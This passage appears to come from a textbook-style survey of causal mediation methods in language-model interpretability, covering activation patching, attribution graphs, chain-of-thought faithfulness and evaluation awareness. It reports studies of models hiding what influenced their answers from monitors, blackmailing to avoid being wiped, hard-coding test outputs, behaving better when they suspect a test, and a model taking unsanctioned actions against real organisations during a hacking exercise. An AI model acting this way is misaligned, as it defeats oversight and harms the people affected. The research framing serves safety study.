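This changes the meaning of "direct" from the last section, where a component's direct effect was its influence on the output that didn't go through later components. Here the direct effect is the prompt's, and it covers every route to the output that avoids the chosen component, including routes through dozens of other heads. The indirect effect covers everything that goes through the component, including how later components respond to it.

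Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this design to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". They replaced "nurse" with "man" and measured the shift in the relative probability of "he" and "she", which is the total effect. Then they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave a single neuron or attention head the value it had with "man". The resulting shift was the indirect effect through that component. They found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the bias.

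### Denoising and noising

Later work usually starts from a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, where it does not. There are two ways to patch between them.

Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the component's output.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but insert the recorded output in place of the component's own, and let everything after it respond.
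3. Subtract the outcome of an ordinary corrupted run from the result.

Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the component's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt with the recorded output inserted, and let everything after it respond.
3. Subtract the result from the outcome of an ordinary clean run.

If the corrupted prompt is the baseline (0) and the clean prompt is the treatment (1), denoising measures Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the pure indirect effect of the prompt through the component. Noising measures Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), the total indirect effect, which also includes the interaction between the component and the paths that bypass it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat noising as the usual procedure, but Méloux and colleagues note that several popular automated methods restore clean values instead.

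Denoising and noising can give very different results in the either-or and both-needed systems from the worked examples, which act like OR and AND gates. If two components form an OR gate, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one has no effect because the other is still clean. If they form an AND gate, denoising one has no effect, but noising one destroys the answer.

Path patching measures how much of the prompt's effect travels through one connection, from component A to component B. The experimenter runs the clean prompt with A's corrupted output, holds the other components between A and B at their clean values, and records what B produces. A final clean run with B set to that recorded value gives a path-specific effect. Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look alike when researchers patch whole components: A may affect the output only through B, or A may affect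 the output directly while B takes A's signal as input and strengthens or weakens it.

### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction depends on how sharply the model's response bends between the two prompts. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and δ_B the change in everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream. Let Ψ be the outcome as a function of the stream at that point. Then

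interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the states of the stream in the four runs Y(0, M(0)), Y(0, M(1)), Y(1, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)).

For example, suppose the stream is a single number z, the outcome is z², and the component and its bypass each add 1 to z when the prompt changes from corrupted to clean. The outcome is 0 with neither change, 1 with either one and 4 with both. Denoising the component raises the outcome by 1, from 0 to 1, and noising it lowers the outcome by 3, from 4 to 1. The difference of 2 between these effects equals the second derivative of z² multiplied by the product of the two changes.

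The interaction is zero if the component has the same output on both prompts, if nothing else changes, or if Ψ is flat (affine) over the parallelogram. Its size is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the greatest curvature between the prompts. Similar prompts should therefore give similar results in both directions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this when they ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The rank correlation between the pure and total indirect effects was 0.919 for pairs of similar prompts and 0.509 for dissimilar ones. In the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

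Using only similar prompts misses some heads. In a dissimilar pair, the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, so it lacks the repeated name that several heads detect. Noising ranks L5H5, one of these heads, second in the model with dissimilar pairs but outside the top 26 with similar pairs.

### Heads that one measure hides

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated both effects on the logit difference for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of dissimilar prompts. The table shows some of the heads, with their ranks in brackets.

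| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (denoising) | Total indirect effect (noising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
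| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but corrupting it while everything else is clean lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The effect of L9H6 even changes sign. Putting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference, but so does replacing that output with the corrupted one in a clean run. On the same prompts in a real language model, L9H6 is therefore the second most helpful head by denoising but one of the three most harmful by noising.

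Noising also makes backup heads harder to find. The four backup heads that behave like name movers in ordinary runs rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect.

Denoising misses most of a different group, the nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information about its position (the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads). All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them, L5H5, does under denoising. Their output helps only when the later heads that use it are also in their clean state, so inserting it into a corrupted run changes almost nothing.

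These figures are averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs was larger than the size of its average, so a head's average effect can be a poor guide to its effect on any one prompt.

### Heads that change sides

A head's interaction with the whole rest of the model does not show which other heads are responsible. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised heads together and calculated

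fall from noising A and B = total indirect effect of A + total indirect effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is how much A's effect changes when B has its corrupted value. If it is positive, each head matters more without the other, as we would expect if they back each other up.

Three of the four backups that resemble name movers failed this test. Their effects hardly changed when the experimenters noised the three name movers, although their individual interactions were negative. L10H2, whose own interaction was small, behaved much more like a backup, and its total indirect effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of L11H2 changed sign, which no score computed for that head alone could reveal. It lowered the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers were intact and raised it by 0.24 when they were noised.

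The same thing happens with large groups. A "circuit" is the set of components that researchers believe performs a task, and they often judge its faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour is lost. For the 26-head IOI circuit, noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and noising only the 26 lowered it by 4.75. Noising all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone. The three drops came in the same order on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs.

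The explanation is a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other 118 heads. These heads contribute 1.44 towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08 when the circuit has its corrupted values. They then push towards the wrong name, so silencing them helps. A faithfulness score measures their contribution only when the circuit is intact. It is the total indirect effect of the prompt through the heads outside the circuit, and it doesn't show what those heads would do if the circuit failed.

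Single-component scores also mislead on another task besides IOI, completing year ranges. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small favours endings above 32. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered this preference by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

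Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against removing the interaction, even though it makes results harder to interpret. Reporting only pure effects misses the heads that work in context, and using similar prompts misses some of the same heads. Calculating every cross-interaction exactly would require testing every subset of components, and just 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

They propose reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. In the IOI circuit its sign and size follow the heads' roles:

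- **Negative interaction, with a larger pure than total effect:** the head contributes less when the rest of the model is clean. Most name movers and their closest imitators fit this pattern.
- **Positive interaction, with a pure effect near zero:** the head depends on others being in their clean state. The nine heads that track the repeated name fit it, and so, roughly, do the S-inhibition heads.
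- **Positive interaction, with a negative pure effect:** the head works against the right answer, but less so when the rest of the model is clean. These are the negative name movers.

Patterns like these refine the description of interactions as AND and OR gates, because a positive interaction can mean either that a head depends on the others or that the others suppress it. When an interaction of any kind is large, a ranking of single components may miss mechanisms that appear only when researchers remove groups.

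The proposal has been worked out mainly on the IOI circuit, which is unusually easy to interpret. Wang and colleagues had already found its groups of components by hand, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check the interactions against them. In a model whose components do not divide into clear groups, an interaction would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Interactions can suggest candidate groups, which researchers still have to test.

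### Patching part of a component

A head or an MLP layer usually carries several kinds of information, and many researchers believe that models store each kind along its own direction in the space of activations. They therefore patch along a single direction v and leave the rest of the activation alone:

patched activation = original activation + (p_source − p_original) v

Here p is the length of an activation's projection onto v. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have the intended effect through a route the model does not normally use.

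Their simplest example is a constructed network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3, which equals x. Only H3 carries x to the output, because H1 has no connection to the output and H2 is always 0. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x = 5 along the direction that mixes H1 and H2 equally, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in H1 to activate the dormant H2, while H3 stays at 1.

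Comparing denoising with noising does not reveal the problem here, because both give an effect of 4, the whole of the total effect. The interaction is zero because the network is linear. Patching H3 alone also gives 4. Patching H1 and H2 in full reveals the problem, because it gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. A longer version of the paper, also titled *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), points out that patching along a direction separates quantities that ordinarily change together, and that patching a whole component cannot do this.

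Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired behaviour. The target was the order of the two names in an IOI sentence. A direction in the MLP layer of layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Without the part of that direction that has no connection to the output, the reduction was 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP layer increased the logit difference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, or 127.5% without its disconnected part, and patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. (A reduction above 100% means that the model on average comes to prefer the other name.)

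They found a stronger version in GPT-2 XL with facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. DAS could find directions that changed the answer, but removing their disconnected parts eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing. Each such patch corresponds to a small permanent edit of the model's weights, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them.

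Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They show that H3, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along H3 gives 5, but removing H3's disconnected part reduces this to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

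Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and often see rates around 85% in their own work. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for other pairs. They also say the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

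The H3 calculation shows that removing the disconnected part is not a safe test by itself. Patching the whole component is more informative because it distinguishes H3 from the mixture of H1 and H2 in the toy network, and the residual stream direction from the MLP direction in GPT-2 small. The remaining disagreement is largely about which claim a patch is meant to support. Changing the MLP direction can influence the answer, but the experiments give no reason to think that the model uses that direction to track the order of names.

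Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, make a similar distinction between harmless and misleading departures from a model's natural activations. They show that patching often produces activations unlike any the model produces by itself, and they found this with three common methods, including DAS. For instance, if natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. A departure is harmless if later layers do not respond to it, and misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. The same departure can be harmless for a claim about the output and misleading for a claim about a layer in between. As a partial remedy, they add a training penalty that keeps patched activations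 close to natural ones.

### Attribution graphs

Patching one component at a time does not show how the components connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for mapping these connections for a single prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, which links the words of the prompt to features inside the model and then to the answer.

Anthropic's researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that are mostly inactive at any one time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt they substitute these features for the MLP layers, add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. Once those are frozen, a feature's input is simply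 the sum of its incoming links:

link from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

A link is therefore the direct effect of one feature on another, with all other features and the attention patterns held fixed. To measure influence over several steps, the researchers first make all the links positive (or drop the negative ones), then multiply the links along each path and add up the products. This prevents opposing paths from cancelling, as they would in a total effect.

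Freezing attention removes one of the main ways a prompt can affect an answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer by changing where the model attended. They write that in many cases this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention as well.

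The graphs describe the substitute network, so the researchers test them by changing features in the original model. The result depends on which later values they allow to respond. In their main procedure, constrained patching, they choose a range of layers, change a feature's contribution within it, and hold the rest of the MLP output in that range at its recorded values. They let later layers respond but keep the attention patterns frozen throughout.

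One of their examples is an 18-layer model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Analytics" act mostly through features from layer 13 onwards that promote the letters of the acronym. If the range ends before layer 13, those features can respond, so suppressing "Analytics" has a large effect. Extending the range further holds them fixed, and the effect shrinks towards the direct effect. For each test, the researchers reported the range with the largest effect on the answer, which makes it easier to confirm a suspected link than to refute one.

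The broader tests gave mixed results. Influence summed over paths predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than direct links alone. For pairs of features, influence and the measured effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72. When the researchers made the same change in both networks, the responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on nearby layers than for its total effect on an answer many layers later.

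### How stable the findings are

Even when the procedure is fixed, the circuit it finds depends on the prompts and settings. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts for the same task was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

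When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same set of prompts, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of connections they shared divided by the number in either circuit. The overlap was about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Circuits in Llama-3.2-1B were less stable than those in GPT-2 small.

Small technical choices mattered even more. For the task of completing a year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, replacing activations with averages and summing the scores produced a circuit of 28 connections. Using activations from a corrupted prompt and taking the median score produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their outputs differed from the full model's 19% and 20% of the time, so faithfulness alone could not show which was better.

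Méloux and colleagues say the instability could mean that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, or it could come from small samples and poor approximations, which better methods might fix. They measured exact effects only in GPT-2 small, and all their tasks follow simple rules. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples of the prompts.

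## Whether written reasoning carries the cause of an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called the chain of thought, unlike the activations that patching experiments study. Leading AI companies already use monitors, often other language models, to search it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitors can only find what is in the text, so researchers want to know whether it includes the causes of the answer.

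In most of these experiments, the treatment is a hint or another feature of the prompt, the mediator is the chain of thought, and the outcome is the answer. The prompt can affect the answer directly, because it is still part of the model's input when the model answers, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning the model writes first.

### The hint test

The standard experiment has three steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
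2. Ask it again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Researchers call the reasoning unfaithful if the model switches its answer without acknowledging the hint. This matters for oversight because the hint stands in for more serious influences. A model that can adopt a professor's opinion without mentioning it might also cheat on a test or discriminate against a job applicant without revealing this in its reasoning.

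The switch shows that the hint has a total effect on the answer. Step 3 only examines the wording of the mediator, so the test does not show which route the effect took. The model may have selected the hinted answer first and then written a justification for it, or the hint may have biased the reasoning, which then produced the answer.

The measured rate of faithful reasoning also depends on how acknowledgements are detected. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared two automatic detection methods, which classed 69.7% and 82.6% of the reasoning as faithful. The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

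### Swapping in hinted reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured the two routes separately. They began with the standard test on three small open models, using three kinds of hint. The first was a professor's opinion. The second gave the answer in metadata, a piece of code next to the question. The third used black squares to mark the right answers to some worked examples and the suggested answer to the question itself. The models failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of switches for every combination of model, hint and question set, and in nearly all switches under the metadata and black-square hints.

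Zaman and Srivastava then took reasoning that did not mention the hint and recombined it with the two prompts. Let x be the question alone and x_h the question with the hint. Let c and c_h be the reasoning the model wrote for each, and p_h the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The effects of the hint on that probability are

direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

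To measure the indirect effect, they gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it had written with the hint. If that reasoning had no influence of its own, the probability of the hinted answer would stay the same. With the professor hint, that probability changed for all three models on all three question sets.

In one of their examples, a model was asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it reasoned that the path must be complete and answered "closed". With a metadata hint towards "open", it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed and answered "open". The hint appears nowhere in the reasoning, but anyone who accepts the step from "unobstructed" to "open" will reach the hinted answer.

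The relative size of the direct and indirect effects depended on the hint. They were often similar for the professor hint. The direct effect usually dominated for the metadata hint, which explicitly contains the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger for the subtler black-square hint.

In Qwen-3-32B, a larger model built for long reasoning, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both sets of questions, meaning that the reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. But on one set, the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer on 173 of 229 questions, so the direct effect, the interaction or both must have outweighed the indirect effect. A researcher who measured only the indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the hint makes the model less likely to give the hinted answer.

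Both formulas use the run without a hint as the baseline, so they give the pure direct and pure indirect effects. These may not add up to the total effect, because neither formula uses p_h(x_h, c_h), the ordinary run with the hint. If the hint and the hinted reasoning reinforce each other, the pure indirect effect understates how much the reasoning matters when the hint is present.

Another reason for caution about the indirect effect is that part of it may come from the model repeating an answer stated in its chain of thought, without using the argument before it. Most of the chains of thought that Zaman and Srivastava print as examples end by naming an answer.

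The language model that judged whether reasoning acknowledged the hint was also unreliable on individual cases, although the overall rate of acknowledgement it reported was about right. On 100 switches that the researchers labelled by hand, its accuracy was 80%, its precision was 36% (the share of its reported acknowledgements that were real) and its recall was 31% (the share of real acknowledgements that it found). These figures imply that it reported 14 acknowledgements, of which 5 were real, while the researchers found 16.

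Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held. One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. In the main experiment, this replacement changed the answer in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, which suggests that the model had been using the text.

They also argue that reasoning that doesn't acknowledge a hint is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 chains of thought that led to the professor's answer, at least one acknowledged the hint close to 90% of the time for one small model. Extra samples made little difference under the other two hints. Even for the professor hint, this result is of limited help to oversight, because a monitor normally reads only the chain of thought that produced the answer.

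### How the influence builds up

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of the reasoning carry a hint's influence. They found 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the chain of thought, and recorded the model's answers over 100 completions. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

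The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, not suddenly at any one sentence. The model did not immediately notice and correct the bias in the text it was continuing. Across all the chains of thought collected, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On this view, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and no single sentence is a lie that a monitor could catch.

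The gradual rise in the curves shows how the text leads to the answer, but not how much of the text is due to the hint. All 40 chains of thought ended in the hinted answer, and transplanting one that reached the same answer without a hint would also make that answer more likely.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Models almost never mention such biases, but on average the kinds of sentence that appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the total effect of the name on the decision. This figure comes from a regression, whereas the transplant results came from intervening in the reasoning.

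### Why resampling differs from editing

The simplest way to test whether a sentence matters is to delete or replace it. Macar and colleagues found that if the new sentence is one the model would not have written at that point, it may seem out of place, and the model may ignore or correct it. They also found that when researchers delete a sentence, the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Later components can similarly make up for the loss of an attention head.

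Resampling avoids the first problem. The researchers cut the reasoning off just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and pick continuations that express the idea they want to test. They compared the two methods in simulations where models can commit blackmail by threatening to expose private information. Inserting sentences they had written themselves or copied from elsewhere, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, changed behaviour little on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced in context had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

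To deal with the second problem, Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until an idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. They used this method to study why models resort to blackmail. In the scenario, an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four open models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and tested how individual sentences affected the final response.

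Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took only one to four attempts to remove. Removing them barely changed what the models did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the final response with and without these sentences was about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means the probabilities are identical. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

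The stated motive therefore seems to have had little effect on the decision, but the models may still have had that motive. The threat of being wiped could have influenced them through the plans they wrote or through internal activity that didn't appear in the text. This is why Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding. The method also keeps only continuations in which an idea never returns, and whatever kept the idea out may also have affected the decision.

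### When models ignore edited steps

Some systems have a model fill in a checklist, grading rubric or similar structure before it decides, in the hope that a person can change the decision by correcting the structure. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 models and four tasks in *Breaking the Chain*. In each task, a fixed rule, such as adding up the points in a rubric, determines the decision from the structure, so every edit implies one correct decision.

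Researchers counted how often a model's decision matched the intermediate structure it had written, and how often it matched both before and after that structure was edited. The second rate was about 20 percentage points lower on average in three of the tasks, and 7 points lower in the fourth. The largest drop came when Qwen3-235B wrote out the intermediate steps of short programs and then predicted their output. Its predictions matched its own steps 74% of the time, but matched both its own steps and the edited ones only 16% of the time. Agreement between the steps and the answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on the steps, since a capable model can work out both from the program.

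Part of the gap arose because the models had trouble applying the rule. When they only had to pass the structure to a software tool that applied it, the gap fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. But on the programming task, Somov and colleagues conclude that the stronger models had been skipping the steps and computing the answer from the code. Firmer instructions to follow the edited structure helped little. Training a model to prefer answers that followed the edits helped more, and raised Qwen-3 8B's score before and after edits from 52% to 73% on chemistry grading.

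These edits are made in place, so they have the weaknesses that Macar and colleagues describe. A model may reject a false step because it conflicts with the program, but still rely on its steps in ordinary use, where the steps and the program agree. But a teacher who corrects a rubric needs to know whether the grade will reflect the correction, and the effect of an edit is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

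### Influence that a reader cannot see

An indirect effect shows that influence passes through the text, but not that a reader could see it there. Nobody could detect the metadata hint from the sentence about an unobstructed electrical path, for example. Critics of written reasoning are right that it often fails to reveal what changed an answer, but they go too far if they infer from a missing acknowledgement that the text had no influence. As its defenders point out, reasoning that omits a hint can still help to produce the answer. The defenders go too far if they infer from an indirect effect that a monitor would catch the cause.

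Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found strong influence and almost no disclosure in the same case. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of a patient's details. The researchers looked at cases where it gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without reasoning, so the reasoning could not be a justification for an answer the model already had. They then removed the line about the patient's sex and calculated

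R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the right diagnosis with and without that line. R is a minimum estimate of the share of right diagnoses that the patient's sex influenced. It averaged 19%, yet the model almost never presented sex as a factor in its reasoning.

To find out how the patient's sex affected the diagnosis, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the sex and cut it off where the answer settled. They then added the sex to the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed, and made the model answer. They measured this direct effect of sex on the diagnosis for one of the ten conditions, and it was about 7% of the total effect. The remaining 93% or so, the total indirect effect, depended on the reasoning changing.

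The 93% could include influence that passed through the model's internal activations alone, because Bürger and colleagues held fixed both the text and the activations that the model had computed while writing it. Zaman and Srivastava swapped only the text.

The thyroid result limits a common defence of monitoring, which holds that a model's reasoning reveals what matters when a task is too hard to do without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found support for this defence in 11 recent models. Simple hints gave a wrong answer in the text around the question, while complex hints required the model to work that answer out. All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance, often without acknowledging them. Most models followed complex hints without acknowledging them at a rate close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed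 complex hints often but almost always disclosed them. When a model did not follow a complex hint, the experiment could not show whether it was unable to decode the hint or disinclined to use it.

These findings are compatible. A model that decodes a complex hint needs steps devoted to the hint, and it usually writes them down. But a patient's sex can bias steps the model would have written anyway. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish reasoning a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning it needs to process a particular factor. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when the factor requires many consecutive steps of its own.

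A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three language models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It gave the right grade 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified whether a misleading appeal to authority had changed the answer in all 22 cases. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

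### Training the prompt to act through the reasoning

Developers may be able to use training to change the route from prompt to answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, modified reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to discourage shortcuts that bypass the written reasoning. One method stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the training algorithm updates the model. Another lets only the positions that hold the reasoning contribute directly to the update, and it gave the most consistent results.

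The researchers first trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model followed the hint but seldom mentioned it. All four of their methods made it mention the hint much more often. To check whether these mentions influenced the answer, they changed the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. After ordinary training, changing the hint in the prompt affected the answer more. After three of the four methods, changing it in the reasoning affected the answer about as much or more.

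The models often kept using the shortcuts. In a second task, models repaired faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to hard-code the expected outputs and passed only about a third of the hidden tests. With ordinary training, the hard-coding almost never appeared in the reasoning, but with three of the new methods it often did. In a third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without hints and then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model but mentioned them far more often.

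Jia and colleagues also measured how much the answer changes when the model loses access to its reasoning. Among cases where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a DeepSeek model 54.3%, yet losing the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less. This casts doubt on the idea that relying on reasoning and disclosing a hint go together. Jia and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in the measure, but a model may also be able to depend heavily on its reasoning without disclosing what shaped it, as Qwen3-8B did with the thyroid patients.

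## Safety tests and the model's belief that it is being tested

Developers usually judge safety training by putting a model in situations where it could do something harmful and comparing how often it does so before and after training. But a model sometimes recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and training makes it suspect tests more often, its test results will improve even if its behaviour in ordinary use does not.

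In this setting, the treatment is safety training, the mediator is evaluation awareness, and the outcome is misbehaviour in a test. The total effect of the training includes any reduction in misbehaviour that comes from greater awareness. Developers want to know how much the training reduces misbehaviour without that increase in awareness.

A recent dispute is about this distinction. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had overstepped the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but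 according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models were aware of the evaluation.

### How a test can overstate the effect of training

Consider an invented example, in which a developer runs the same test before and after safety training.

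| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model is aware of the test | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour in unaware runs | 12% | 8% |
| Misbehaviour in aware runs | 2% | 0.5% |
| Misbehaviour in all runs | 10% | 2% |

The last row is the average of the two above it, weighted by how common each kind of run is:

before: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%

after: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%

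Training reduces the rate of misbehaviour in the test from 10% to 2%, a total effect of 8 points. Suppose the model never suspects a test in deployment, and its rate of misbehaviour there falls only from 12% to 8%. This fall of 4 points is the controlled direct effect of training with awareness absent. Someone relying on the test would conclude that training removed four fifths of the misbehaviour, when in deployment it removed one third. They would also underestimate the deployed model's rate of misbehaviour by a factor of four.

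We can also split the total effect as before. If training had left awareness at 20%, the rate after training would have been 6.5%, so the pure direct effect is a fall of 3.5 points. If awareness had risen to 80% without any other change, the rate would have been 4%, so the pure indirect effect is a fall of 6 points. Together these falls exceed the total effect by 1.5 points. This difference is the interaction, and it arises because the trained model already misbehaves less when it is unaware of being tested, so awareness prevents less misbehaviour.

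The pure direct effect is the wrong figure for deployment because it keeps awareness at the 20% found in the original test. The controlled direct effect sets awareness to zero, which is still an approximation, because a model may also suspect a test in deployment. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of awareness in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, as it answered prompts from real conversations. In its reasoning, the model treated the prompt as an attempt to evaluate it in 9.5% of cases. Some of those users may in fact have been testing a chatbot's limits.

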